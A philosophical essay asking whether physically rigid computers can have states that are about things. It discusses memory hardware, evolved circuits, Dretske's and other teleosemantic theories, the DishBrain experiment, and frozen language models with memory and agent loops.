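A factory builds a chip's transistors and metal wires from etched layers, and they stay in place afterward. Over years of use, electric current pushes some metal atoms along the wires, which is one way old chips fail. Otherwise, this part of the chip fits Fitch's description of it as rigid. But the contents of the chip's memory change constantly, and each change is a physical event.

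A computer's working memory stores each bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. A charged capacitor stands for one digit and an uncharged one for the other. The charge leaks away, so the computer has to read and restore it many times a second. Working memory is rather like a synapse in that both change quickly and need constant upkeep. Flash memory, which stores the photographs on a phone, lasts longer. A voltage forces electrons through a thin insulating barrier onto a layer from which they cannot easily escape, and they stay there for years without power. Their presence changes the voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct, so the phone can later detect whether they are there.

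Other devices store information by moving atoms. A phase-change memory cell contains a speck of material whose atoms can form an orderly crystal or a disordered jumble. A short, strong pulse of current melts the speck, which then cools too fast for its atoms to line up again. A gentler pulse gives them time to line up. The disordered state resists current much more than the crystal does, and either state remains when the power is off.

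A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has previously passed through it. In some memristors, a voltage moves ions (charged atoms) to new positions within a thin film. Baulin, Füchslin and colleagues (2026), in *Material-Based Intelligence*, give an ion-based memristor as an example of what they call active memory. The arrangement of its ions records past events and also affects how much current flows the next time. They would call a scratch on a table passive memory, because it records an event but has no further role in what the table does. They class the chemical tags on a bacterium's receptors as active memory too, because the tags adjust how sensitive the cell is now.

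Phase-change cells and memristors come surprisingly close to literally "rearranging their own structure". Their atoms take up new positions in response to events, and the new arrangement alters what happens later. Strengthening a synapse can also involve only molecular changes within a structure far too small to see. A defender of the material version presumably wants to count those changes, and so can't easily exclude memristors on the grounds that moving a few ions is too small a change.

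A better objection is that a memristor does not bring about its own changes as a neuron brings about the growth of a spine. In an ordinary memory chip, a separate circuit controls when the memristor's ions move by sending a pulse, and a program determines what the circuit stores. This objection is more about who or what controls the change than about the material, so a device that controlled its own changes could avoid it.

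Reconfigurable chips come closer to rewiring. The most common kind, the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), contains many small cells and a grid of wires between them. Bits in the chip's memory control electronic switches that determine what each cell does and which other cells it gets signals from. An engineer can turn the chip into a different circuit in seconds by writing new bits. This changes how the existing wires are connected but adds no new ones.

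### Following a single weight

A weight in an artificial neural network is a number that changes as the network learns. Suppose a barber has an app that predicts how long a new customer will wait. It multiplies the number of people ahead by a single weight, currently 0.50 hours per person. With two people ahead, it predicts 0.50 × 2 = 1.00 hour. The customer waits 0.90 hours, so the prediction was 0.10 hours too long.

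To correct the weight, the program works out a gradient, which measures how quickly the error would grow if the weight increased. With a common measure of error, half the square of the difference between prediction and result, the gradient is that difference multiplied by the input: 0.10 × 2 = 0.2. The program then moves the weight a little way in the direction that reduces the error. If the step size is 0.1, the new weight is

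0.50 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48.

The next time two people are waiting, the app predicts 0.48 × 2 = 0.96 hours. This is still too long, but the error has fallen from 0.10 to 0.06.

Inside the computer, this correction is a change in electric charge. In the common 32-bit number format, the patterns for 0.50 and 0.48 differ in 15 bits. If the program writes the new number over the old one in working memory, 15 capacitors either charge or discharge. When the app makes its next prediction, the processor reads those capacitors, and their changed charges lead to different voltages in the multiplication circuits. What happened to one customer has changed the machine's physical state, which changes its forecast for the next customer.

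The chip's wires and transistors have not moved, so the app fails the material version of Fitch's argument, but it meets the basic requirement of the stored-state version. The app may not complete the loop, because its forecasts may have little effect on how long people wait. A dart-throwing robot controlled by the same kind of correction does complete it. The robot throws, a camera shows where the dart landed, and the result changes the stored numbers that control the next throw.

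Artificial networks with billions of weights use the same kind of rule, with backpropagation calculating a gradient for every weight. Brains probably do not learn this way. According to Fitch, no known biological mechanism could carry error signals for particular synapses back across several neurons, although something similar happens inside a single cell, where electrical signals travel backwards into the dendrites. The difference is important for understanding brains but matters less here, because the argument in the Edge essay requires a lasting change that comes from the results of acting and does not specify a learning rule.

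### Chips that imitate brains

Engineers have also built "neuromorphic" chips, which copy some features of nervous systems. Intel's research chip Loihi, introduced in 2017, has room for about 130,000 artificial neurons and 130 million synapses, spread over 128 cores. The artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses, as real ones do. Each core has circuits that adjust the strengths of its synapses by a rule that uses information such as when the neurons on either side fired. Loihi can therefore learn without another computer calculating the adjustments.

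Loihi nevertheless stores the strengths of its synapses as bits in ordinary electronic memory, and its users choose the learning rule. A neuromorphic chip can therefore resemble a brain in how it learns while being as physically fixed as a laptop chip. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta observes that most neuromorphic systems use conventional silicon technology and resemble brains only if one leaves out the brain's chemical signalling. She adds that the plasticity of real neurons depends on chemical processes that the usual network models do not represent, so it is no surprise that animals and these models learn at very different rates.

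Chirimuuta argues that brains and chips differ because evolution and engineers faced different demands. Someone who signals with her forearm could use two positions, up and down, which are easy to tell apart but convey only one bit. She could convey much more by using every angle in between, but that code would depend on how an arm bends and would be hard to transfer to a flag or a candle. Brains had to evolve to run on little energy, so Chirimuuta thinks they probably exploit every useful property of their cells in this way. Computer engineers want machines that anyone can reprogram, so they make the physical details irrelevant. Chirimuuta concludes that, in biology, plasticity of function depends on plasticity of the hardware, and that brain-like performance probably requires something like living tissue.

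Chirimuuta's argument supports Fitch's contrast between neurons and transistors and explains why it exists, but it is about the resources needed to reproduce what a system does. She calls a system "practically medium dependent" if no description of it is both rich enough to account for everything it can do and simple enough to run on a very different material with available resources. A machine that needed a power station to do what a brain does on a few watts would be impractical, but that would not show that its thoughts were about nothing. Chirimuuta also acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much molecular detail matters, and she cites an extremely simplified model of the cortex that did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

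Some recent devices make chips physically more like neurons. In 2025, Joshua Yang's group at the University of Southern California built an artificial neuron around a memristor in which silver ions move. They stacked its parts so that it takes up about the area of a single transistor, whereas earlier designs needed tens or even hundreds of transistors. In the same year, Jun Yao's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst used protein nanowires from bacteria to make an artificial neuron that works at about 0.1 volts, close to the voltages in living neurons. Both results are mainly about how a neuron fires, while Fitch's argument is about how it changes afterwards.

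Baulin and colleagues want to build materials that adapt by themselves, but they acknowledge that this goal is far off. They write that present devices often rely on external programming, respond mainly to inputs specified in advance, and have little capacity to improve without outside control. They describe some ways forward, including a theoretical model of a network of springs whose natural lengths slowly adjust under strain. These adjustments help the network settle into good solutions later, without anyone specifying which solutions are good. If engineers could build such a network at a useful scale, it would be much harder to attribute the changes to an outside circuit.

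### A circuit that nobody designed

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an older experiment that tests the idea of a rigid chip in another way. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, presented it at a conference in 1996. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He had a computer evolve the circuit on a reconfigurable chip instead of designing it himself.

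A circuit with a clock can do the task easily by timing the incoming waves. Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip. He used 100 cells in one corner of it. Each cell passes on a signal in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second. He reports that many people thought it could not be done.

A string of 1,800 bits determined what the 100 cells did and how they were connected. The computer began with fifty random strings and loaded each in turn onto the real chip. It played each circuit five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order, and gave it a score that depended on how much its average output differed between the tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of strings that had scored well, usually with a few bits altered at random.

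No circuit in the first generation could do anything useful, and the best one output a steady 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best circuit was more or less copying its input. After 650 generations it was clearly starting to respond differently to the two tones, and by generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000. At five seconds per test, the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

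Only 32 of the 100 cells affected the circuit's performance, and some of those had no connected path to the output. When Thompson held these cells at a constant value, the circuit performed worse, in one case much worse. He suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic effects. A human engineer would normally treat both as a nuisance and design around them.

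The circuit also depended on temperature and on the part of the chip it used. It worked perfectly across the range of about ten degrees in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady outside that range, when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. He then loaded the final population on to a different corner of the same chip. The previous best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, although another member of the population was almost perfect there, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a later collection of anecdotes, gives a little more dramatic account, in which the circuit worked only at the temperature of the lab and exploited the manufacturing peculiarities of that one chip.

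Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found a stronger dependence on the individual chip in a similar experiment with modern hardware. They evolved a circuit that produces pulses at a chosen rate, then copied its bits to three other chips of the same model. Two produced no measurable output, and the third produced pulses at a completely different frequency. Ordinary software does the same thing on different laptops because engineers have made sure that small differences between the chips do not matter. The evolved circuit's behaviour depended on the particular piece of silicon as well as the stored bits.

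In Thompson's experiment, evolution changed 1,800 bits stored on the chip and kept the patterns that happened to use odd effects between neighbouring cells. The silicon and metal that produced those effects were the same at the end of the experiment as at the start. The result depends on the chip's material form to a degree that is unusual in electronics, but evolution changed only the chip's stored states.

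The experiment also does not satisfy Fitch's requirement that a system find its response through its own trial and error. A desktop computer ran the trials, and Thompson decided what counted as success. He had to choose the scoring method carefully, because earlier attempts that checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold had failed. The process resembles natural selection more than a cell's learning within its lifetime, and the circuit learned nothing more after the process stopped. So although nobody designed the circuit, Thompson gave it the job of telling tones apart, just as the bottler gave Dennett's coin tester its job.

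### What becomes of the premises?

Premise 1, that living brains close the loop, is well supported for learning. Experience alters synapses, spines and connections, and animals learn less well when experimenters prevent these changes. The evidence does not show that every change of form comes from the animal's own actions, and it does not yet show much connection between individual experience and the long-lived chemical tags on DNA. But Fitch needs only some changes of the right kind, and there are many.

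The truth of premise 2, that a rigid chip cannot close the loop, depends on the version of the argument. On the stored-state version, it is false of ordinary chips, since a robot that corrects its weights after each throw goes through every step. Whether the AI systems people use every day are set up to do this depends more on software than on silicon. On the material version, premise 2 is still true of the robot's processor, but it is doubtful for machines that keep their weights in phase-change cells or memristors, where learning would move atoms into lasting new positions. Such machines partly meet the material version's requirement, because their structure changes, but only between states that a designer has provided.

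Giving the dart-throwing robot a memristor memory would make no more difference to premise 3 than the moving chute did in the letter-sorting machine. The robot would still improve its throws in the same way after the same misses, but ions would move in its memory where only electrons moved before.

Cells still do several things that no chip does, and a defender of Fitch might appeal to one of these instead. Most obviously, cells grow. A neuron makes new proteins from its own genes and builds them into new branches and synapses, whereas a chip's number of transistors is fixed when it is made. Cells also repair themselves by continually replacing worn parts. A chip can sometimes switch to a spare part or route signals around a broken one, but it can't repair the broken part. Whether self-repair has anything to do with meaning is a question for the self-maintenance version of the argument.

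Unlike a brain, a chip can usually change only in those respects that somebody chose to make adjustable. *Real Time Evolvable Hardware for Optimal Reconfiguration of Cusp-Like Pulse Shapers* (2024), a paper on signal-processing electronics, defines evolvable hardware as hardware that modifies its internal structure by itself, while in use, for reasons that no designer foresaw. It might do so when a fault appears or its results get worse. But the formula for the paper's device has four parameters, and engineers wrote that formula. They therefore knew what could change, even if they did not foresee why it would.

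A neuron has many more features that can change than a chip does, including the position of every synapse, the thickness of every dendrite, the placement of its channels and the genes it uses. No one designed this set of possible changes, but it is still finite. For example, vertebrates have more than a hundred types of cadherin, the proteins that control which cells stick together, and a neuron can't use a type outside that set.

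## How could a feedback loop make an inner state about something?

For Fitch's argument to work, the plasticity loop must not only change a system but also explain why some state of that system is about something, and therefore how the state can be wrong. A river's water wears away the outer bank of a bend, the worn bank changes the current, and the new current wears the bank in a different place. This is a feedback loop, yet nobody thinks that the current is about the bank. If the plasticity loop gives brain states content, it must have some feature that the river's loop lacks.

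### Why a causal connection is not enough

The American philosopher Fred Dretske started from a relation he called indication. Roughly, one event indicates another if, in the local circumstances, the first would not happen without the second. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor where only visitors press the button, but not where animals regularly lean on it.

Indication is common, and one event can indicate several things. A wide ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well that year and, in a dry region, that the year was wet. Indication also cannot be false because, as Stich (1990) points out in *Building Belief*, one event indicates another only if the other occurred. When a bell rings and nobody is there, the ring does not indicate a visitor, so it does not indicate one falsely.

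Dretske nevertheless thought that even a cheap compass has a little original intentionality. Suppose that polar bears live at the magnetic pole. The needle indicates the direction of the pole but not of the bears, since it would stay where it was if the bears walked away. It picks out the pole and not the bears without anyone's interpretation. But *Robot Intentionality IV*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains that a compass is never wrong in the way a belief can be. Near a strong magnet, the needle lines up with that magnet's field, and the hiker who relies on it is the one who makes the mistake.

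### Dretske's account of learning

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske tried to show how learning could turn indication into something that can be wrong. His account depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates it with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. Dretske calls this the triggering cause. The structuring cause explains why the system has the connections it has, such as why the thermostat controls a garage door instead of a furnace. Perhaps the owner wanted to let the dog out in hot weather.

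Imagine a young fish in dark water where small shrimp glow. Whenever a glowing speck is in view, the fish enters an internal state, G. Nothing else in these waters glows, so G indicates shrimp. At first, G does not affect how the fish swims.

One day the fish happens to swim towards a speck and gets a meal. This happens several more times, and G gradually gains control of its swimming, so that the fish heads for any speck it sees. Another of its internal states occurs when the water is warm, but that state does not gain control of its swimming, because food is no more common in warm water. A full explanation of why G now controls the fish's swimming must therefore include the fact that G indicates shrimp. On Dretske's view, this gives G the function of indicating shrimp.

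Then an angler lowers a glowing lure. The fish goes into G and swims towards it. Before the fish learned anything, G would just have occurred without a shrimp. Now G has a function and is failing to perform it, as a diseased heart may fail to pump. So G misrepresents the lure as a shrimp, and the fish has something like a false belief.

This content seems to be intrinsic in the sense used here. An engineer gave the strip in a thermostat the function of indicating temperature, but nobody gave G its function. In an essay quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III*, Dretske says that a recipe for thought cannot have other people's interpretations as ingredients, because that would be "like making candy out of candy". An experimenter who trains a rat to press a lever when a light comes on decides which light goes with food, but she doesn't decide what the rat's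 inner state means. The rat would learn the same thing if the light and the food went together by accident.

Lockery and Stich compared the account with what biologists knew about learning in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. The slug has more than twenty sensory neurons that respond to touch on different parts of the siphon and connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. Experimenters repeatedly paired activity in one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail. This strengthened the gill's response to that neuron, but not its response to another sensory neuron that they had not paired with the shock. The change was in the synapse between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron. So a real nervous system contains indicators that gain control of a movement because of what they indicate.

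Two details of this experiment matter for Fitch's argument. First, the slug strengthened a connection it already had, whereas Dretske's talk of wiring things up might suggest a new one. Lockery and Stich say that the physical details are "immaterial" as long as the indicator's causal role explains why the change began. If so, Dretske's account doesn't support the material version of Fitch's argument. Second, the shock came whatever the slug did. Dretske's main example is learning from the results of action, but Lockery and Stich argue that his explanation works equally well here. If they are right, an animal could acquire a state with content without feedback from its own actions.

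### Dretske on machines

Three years earlier Dretske had sounded much more like Searle. In *Machines and the mental* (1985), he wrote that the most sophisticated computers of the day, unlike him, "lack something that is essential". He held that people add by using a calculator, but that the calculator itself does not really add. The numerals on the display mean something to the person who reads them, but that meaning has no influence on what the calculator does.

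The 1988 account describes how meaning could have such an influence, and nothing in it excludes machines. The dart-throwing robot in the previous section seems to qualify. It corrects its stored numbers after every miss, so some state of its camera system comes to control the arm in a particular way because of what that state indicates about the board's position. Dretske's two positions are compatible if the earlier one is about machines whose makers fix every connection in advance.

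He still insisted that a system must acquire such states through its own dealings with its environment. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to him, questions this by distinguishing acquiring a state that represents something from having a state that comes to represent something. An engineer could build a robot fish with G already connected to its fins. On this view, G might come to represent shrimp only once the robot was at work in the right waters, but the engineer could predict that it would.

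A programmer decided what counts as success for the dart-throwing robot, but she did not choose which camera states would come to control the arm, and she may not know which ones did. Someone may still object that whatever the robot's states represent is derived, because its goal came from her. But the fish did not choose its goal either, since natural selection made it find shrimp rewarding. Anyone who grants intrinsic intentionality to the fish and denies it to the robot has to explain why an appetite from evolution is a better starting point than a goal from a programmer.

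### A shrimp, a meal or a glow?

A more serious difficulty for Dretske's account is that G indicates too many things. It indicates shrimp, but also food and a glowing speck. If G's function is to indicate a glowing speck, the fish makes no mistake about the lure, because the lure does glow.

Lockery and Stich raise the problem with Dretske's own example. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they feed on, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid them. The bird then also avoids viceroys, which look the same but are harmless. The state that makes the bird keep away indicates monarchs-or-viceroys. It also had some connection with monarchs, and with foul-tasting monarchs in particular. By Dretske's rule, it represents only the foul-tasting monarchs, because the bird learned only from eating those.

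But suppose that a rat gets food only some of the times it presses a lever during a flash of light. By the same rule, the rat's state would represent only the flashes that led to food. Lockery and Stich find this implausible, since the rat surely learns about the light and keeps pressing when no food comes. They also observe that the rat's state does not distinguish the two kinds of flash. But if that matters, the bird's state must also represent viceroys, because it does not distinguish them from monarchs either, and it would then represent whatever triggers it and never be wrong.

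In Stich's laboratory version, an experimenter closes a switch that turns on a lamp and also closes a second switch, which connects the rat's bar to a supply of Rat Chow. The rat's state now indicates that the lamp is on, that each switch is closed, that pressing the bar will bring Rat Chow, and that pressing it will bring food. It also indicates that the city's power grid is working. Stich agrees that the state does not have the function of indicating anything about the grid, but he can't see how to choose among most of the others.

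This is a real gap, but it is less of a threat than one might expect to the claim that the fish makes a mistake. If G represents a shrimp, food or something worth eating, G is false whenever the lure triggers it. The fish avoids error only if G represents a mere glow, and its inability to tell lures from shrimp is not a good reason to prefer that reading. Lockery and Stich themselves say that a man may believe the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond without knowing how to tell diamonds from fakes.

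Lockery and Stich also use the diamond to argue that human beliefs are far more precise than anything this sort of learning provides. Oedipus believed it would be good to marry Jocasta, but not that it would be good to marry his mother. No history of rewards seems able to distinguish those two beliefs. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske has helped explain only the crudest beliefs. So a feedback loop might make an inner state be about food somewhere ahead and still leave most human thought unexplained.

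Godfrey-Smith (1992) concludes in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but in ways that suggest a better theory. One possible remedy is to rely less on correlation and more on function.

### Functions from evolution and from learning

In the version of teleosemantics that the philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed in 1984, a sign's content is determined by whatever uses the sign, rather than by whatever produces it. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter in a book on biology and philosophy, applies this to monkeys that have different alarm calls for different predators. One call makes them run into the trees, another makes them look up, and a third makes them look down. The call that makes them look up is about eagles because looking up helps monkeys survive when an eagle is near.

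For Millikan, the call could be about eagles even if it were usually wrong. If nine out of ten eagle calls were false alarms, looking up might still be worthwhile, because ignoring the tenth could be fatal. L'Hôte (2009) considers this ability to account for misrepresentation the main advantage of such theories over purely causal ones.

Karen Neander determines what a state represents by looking at the mechanism that produces it. Natural selection favoured a visual system in frogs that responds to small, dark, moving things, so Neander says the resulting state represents small, dark, moving things. On her view, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has seen correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. Millikan thinks the state represents food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors by getting them food, so the state is false when the frog sees a pellet. Dennett thinks nothing could settle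 what the state represents. Millikan and Neander both think there is an answer, but their disagreement about what it is gives Dennett some support.

Both trace functions back to natural selection, although Millikan allows selected learning mechanisms to give new functions to an individual's states. Nicholas Shea treats learning as a source of functions in its own right. On his account, a system has a task if it produces some outcome robustly, in varied circumstances, and its having done so in the past helps to explain why it still does. Natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to an individual organism's survival can bring this about. The system's states then represent the conditions whose correlation with those states explains how it succeeds. The fish reaches shrimp from many directions because earlier approaches brought food, and G helps by correlating with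 where the shrimp are.

| Account | Where the function comes from | What G probably represents | What the material has to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Learning by the individual | A shrimp | Experience changes which states control movement |
| Millikan | Selection of ancestors, directly or through the learning mechanisms they passed on | Food | Selection acts on a line of copies |
| Neander | Selection of the sensory mechanism | A small glowing thing | Selection acts on a line of copies |
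| Shea | Selection, survival or learning from feedback | A shrimp at a certain place | Past success makes the same outcome more likely again |

None of these accounts requires a system to grow branches or to consist of living cells. Millikan's and Neander's do favour organisms in practice, because organisms have ancestors, but engineers also copy designs that work and drop those that don't. Dretske's account and Shea's need something like the stored-state version of Fitch's argument. A change in a synapse would satisfy them, and so would a change in a number. (All four depend on history in some way, so they have trouble with a creature that came into existence by accident a minute ago.)

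### Loops that are about nothing

Even in living tissue, a feedback loop can operate without making anything about something else. Playing tennis changes the bone in a player's upper arm, for example, but the bone is not about tennis. When she serves, her neurons fire, her arm swings and the impact strains the bone. Cells inside the bone respond to the strain, and over months the bone gets thicker, so it bends less when she serves. Players who started young have noticeably thicker bone in the playing arm than in the other. Muscle also remodels itself, as Fitch's example of the jogger shows.

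Fitch could reply that his loop runs through perception and neurons, and that bones do not perceive. But if "perceive" means being aware of something, perception already has the aboutness that the loop is supposed to explain. If it means only that cells respond to an outside physical stimulus and pass on a signal, bone cells do that too.

Dretske's condition does better at excluding the tennis player's bone. In the fish, experience selected one state from several candidates and gave it control over swimming because of what it indicated. No such selection happens in the bone, since its growth response to strain had already evolved. And although the bone's thickness indicates heavy serving, it doesn't control anything for that reason. So the bone is a counterexample to the claim that any plasticity loop is enough, but not to the claim that a loop with this kind of learning is enough.

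The player's bone is a harder case for Millikan's theory. Some bone cells produce a chemical signal under strain, and the signal determines where other cells add material. Both processes presumably evolved because they prevented fractures. By her rules, the signal may well represent strain, and could do so falsely. Some people will take this as proof that her theory counts too many things as representations. In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims describes a range that could accommodate such results. It begins with weak intentionality, in which a simple organism's internal processes steer it towards conditions it needs and away from harmful ones, and ends with concepts that a thinker can use when the thing itself is absent. The player can worry about her serve while lying in bed, and nothing in her bone corresponds to that. But calling the bone's signal weakly intentional is only worthwhile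 if the bone and the player share something that the river lacks, which for Millikan would be a function.

The same point helps answer an objection from the blog Conscious Entities, which argues that an amoeba's directedness is only fitness for something, as a snowbank is fit for an avalanche, plus a purpose that observers read into it. The blog compares this directedness to what the philosopher Paul Grice called natural meaning, as when spots mean measles, and accepts that this is a good place to look for the roots of intentionality. But it argues that such meaning tends to separate into fitness and a purpose supplied by observers, and that without these Fitch has nothing left to build on.

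Function seems to be the remaining explanation for how an inner state could be about something. The fish's connection between G and swimming is there because earlier approaches brought food. No such history explains a snowbank, however well suited it is to an avalanche. The fish's history makes the connection more than merely suited to its effect, whether or not anyone knows or interprets that history. An amoeba's responses may have functions in the same way, from evolution or from its own trial and error. If so, this history gives the responses their direction, which changing shape alone would not do.

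### Does a closed loop point anywhere?

Abramova and Villalobos (2015), in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, deny that living things are directed at anything before observers describe them. They argue against Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne's theory, which attributes a basic intentionality without content to simple organisms, but much of their argument also applies to Fitch's view.

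The argument begins with the fact that organisms respond to some things and not to others, which is also true of everything else. Water mixes with wine but not with oil. An iron bowl reacts with moist air and rusts, but remains a bowl. A candle flame even keeps itself going by exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings, yet few people would say that a flame is about oxygen.

Abramova and Villalobos then turn to goals. A pendulum always swings back to the centre, and the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby remarked that a medieval scientist would have said it "seeks" the centre. We now explain this as stability. Living things are much more complicated, because they keep many quantities stable at once, and keeping one steady often disturbs another. Some of their feedback mechanisms also adjust others. When an animal is short of water, for example, one circuit keeps altering its behaviour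 until some behaviour restores the balance. They think an observer who sees the animal walk to the kitchen for a drink has a good excuse for describing this as pursuing a goal, just as people on Earth do for saying that the sun goes round them. In both cases, they say, the appearance comes from the observer's position.

Ashby's own machine, the Homeostat, makes the comparison awkward for Fitch because it comes close to meeting Fitch's conditions from 2008, yet few people would say it had thoughts about anything, even simple ones. Ashby built it in the 1940s from four linked electromechanical units. When a disturbance pushed a unit's current beyond set limits, a switch moved to a new position and changed how that unit responded to the others. The switches kept moving until the whole machine became stable, and then stayed where they were. The Homeostat therefore coped with disturbances that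 nobody had specified, by something like trial and error, and kept the result in its own structure.

Abramova and Villalobos have another argument that applies directly to the loop, which they take from the biologist Humberto Maturana. An animal's senses affect its muscles through the nervous system, and its muscles affect its senses through the environment, forming a circle. An observer standing in the environment sees an animal directed at the world. But an observer placed in the gap between two neurons could just as well treat that gap as "the world" and the rest of the circuit, including the environment, as directed at it. The circle has no first or last step, so if Fitch uses a closed loop to connect the mind with the world, he seems to lose any reason to say that the mind is about the world and not the other way round.

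As an objection to the bare loop, I find little wrong with this. 

The causes do run both ways around the loop, but the explanation of how the fish came to behave as it does runs only one way. G gained control of the fish's swimming because it correlates with shrimp, whereas the shrimp did not start to glow in order to correlate with G. This history of learning can therefore provide a direction even if the circuit itself has none.

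Abramova and Villalobos would probably answer that an organism does only what its present structure makes it do. Maturana compares it to a boat without oars or a rudder, which drifts wherever the wind and waves push it. This is true of what triggers behavior, but it doesn't explain why the organism has the structure it has. Lockery and Stich note that even a complete account of the circuits would not explain why one rat presses the lever when the light comes on and its identical twin does not, which requires knowing their histories. Abramova and Villalobos also need to explain the observers who ascribe goals to animals, since ascribing a goal to an animal is itself a way of thinking about it. They suggest that content arises with language, as organisms adapt to one another, but they only sketch how.

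van Hateren (2020), in *Constructing a Naturalistic Theory of Intentionality*, tries to get a direction from a loop of self-modification, which makes his theory a close relative of Fitch's. He supposes that every organism contains a process that estimates its own evolutionary fitness, meaning its prospects of surviving and reproducing. When the estimate is low, the organism makes more random changes to its own structure, and when it is high, it makes fewer. Over time, organisms with more accurate estimates do better. An estimate is of the thing estimated, and not the reverse, so van Hateren thinks that this process has the one-sidedness that ordinary causal connections lack. He admits, however, that there is no independent evidence yet that the process exists.

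### Neurons that play Pong

In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, published an experiment that put living neurons without a body in a feedback loop. They grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected the chip to a simulation of the video game Pong, in which a paddle moves up and down to return a ball. They called the system DishBrain.

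Eight of the electrodes gave the cells information about the ball. The ball's height determined which of them delivered pulses, and the pulses came faster as the ball approached the paddle. The computer recorded the cells' activity in other regions of the chip and used it to move the paddle. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a brief, regular burst of stimulation. When it missed, they received four seconds of stimulation at unpredictable places and times. The researchers chose this feedback because of a theory that neurons tend to act in ways that make their input more predictable.

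The researchers compared this arrangement with others that gave the cells less feedback. In one, the cells still received information about the ball, but a silent pause replaced the bursts. In another, a missed ball bounced back and the game went on, so nothing in the cells' input marked the miss. With full feedback, rallies were longer on average in the last fifteen minutes of a twenty-minute session than in the first five. The other arrangements did not produce the same improvement. The cells remained poor players, but the comparison suggests that their improvement depended on the consequences of their activity, and not just on information about the ball.

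The dispute that followed was mostly about words. Kagan and colleagues wrote in their title that the neurons "exhibit sentience", meaning that the cells responded to sensory input through adaptive internal processes. In 2023, Fuat Balcı and a large group of other researchers objected that this stretched the words "sentience" and "intelligence" too far, since most readers take sentience to involve feeling. Kagan's group defended its definition. Many machines might also be sentient by that definition, so the word adds little to the finding that the cells' performance improved.

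How the cells improved is also unclear. They may have learned something about the ball, so that a state indicating its height came to control the paddle, as Dretske's account requires. Or the irregular bursts may have disrupted the network after each miss until it settled into a pattern of activity that led to fewer misses, much as Ashby's switches kept moving until his machine stabilized. Once a culture had improved, researchers could test this by swapping the electrodes that signal high and low balls. If the culture had come to rely on those signals, its play should get worse and then recover.

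Even a clear result would show only what the cells had learned to respond to. The ball was a set of numbers in a computer, and the cells received a series of electrical pulses. Their states might be about the ball, about the pulses or about nothing. The same question would apply to an ordinary program that learned the game from the same pulses, and the fact that DishBrain's neurons are alive does not answer it.

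## Does a model whose weights are frozen after training fail the test?

The weights of the language model behind a typical chatbot do not change while people use it, whereas DishBrain's neurons kept changing while they played. A language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. In training, it repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one, and a program corrects the weights after each batch of errors, much as the barber's app corrected its single weight. The developers then adjust the weights further using people's ratings or automatic checks, freeze them and release the model.

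New versions appear only after the company has trained and tested them separately. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says, "When users are talking to the model, it isn't learning." *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, points out that praising a chatbot's answer does not change the model's weights. If rigid machines cannot have thoughts about things, a frozen model looks like a clear example of a machine without such thoughts.

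### What a frozen model keeps

A model's weights may stay fixed while other numbers in the computer change. As a transformer processes each token, its layers compute numbers called activations. Attention, a part of each layer, uses some of the activations from earlier tokens to process the current one, so the software keeps those in memory. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his sister is allergic to nuts and, twenty messages later, asks for a cake recipe for her. The activations from his first message are still in memory and help keep almonds out of the recipe. The software can discard them when the conversation ends.

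Some products also keep written notes. Lawfare, a site about law and security, mentions "memory" features that bring information about a user into new sessions, and summaries that Anthropic's model Claude writes for itself during long sessions. A note about Ana's allergy could last for years. It would be part of the input at the start of the next conversation, and the same frozen weights would process it.

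Companies also connect language models to tools, creating what are called agents. Suppose a florist asks an agent to fix an order form that rejects phone numbers with spaces. The model writes an edit, and the computer applies it. The model then calls for a test, and the test shows that the form now accepts spaces but still rejects numbers beginning with a plus sign. The software adds this result to the model's input, which produces new activations, and the model writes a different edit.

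Every step of Fitch's loop has a counterpart here. The agent's activity changed the form, the changed form altered what the agent received, and that input changed stored numbers that controlled its next action. On the stored-state version of the argument, the loop is closed while the job lasts. But the weights are the same afterwards, so if another florist brings the same problem tomorrow, the agent is as likely as before to forget the plus sign. A note about plus signs would also close the loop between jobs, if the software loads it next time.

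A critic may object that the note is only another sign, whose meaning comes from people who read English. Even if so, the note can change what the agent does without a person reading it. The critic could also say that activations are too brief to count as plasticity. But on Fitch's own account, a synapse may stay strengthened for only hours, and some agents work on a job for that long.

### When reading examples equals training

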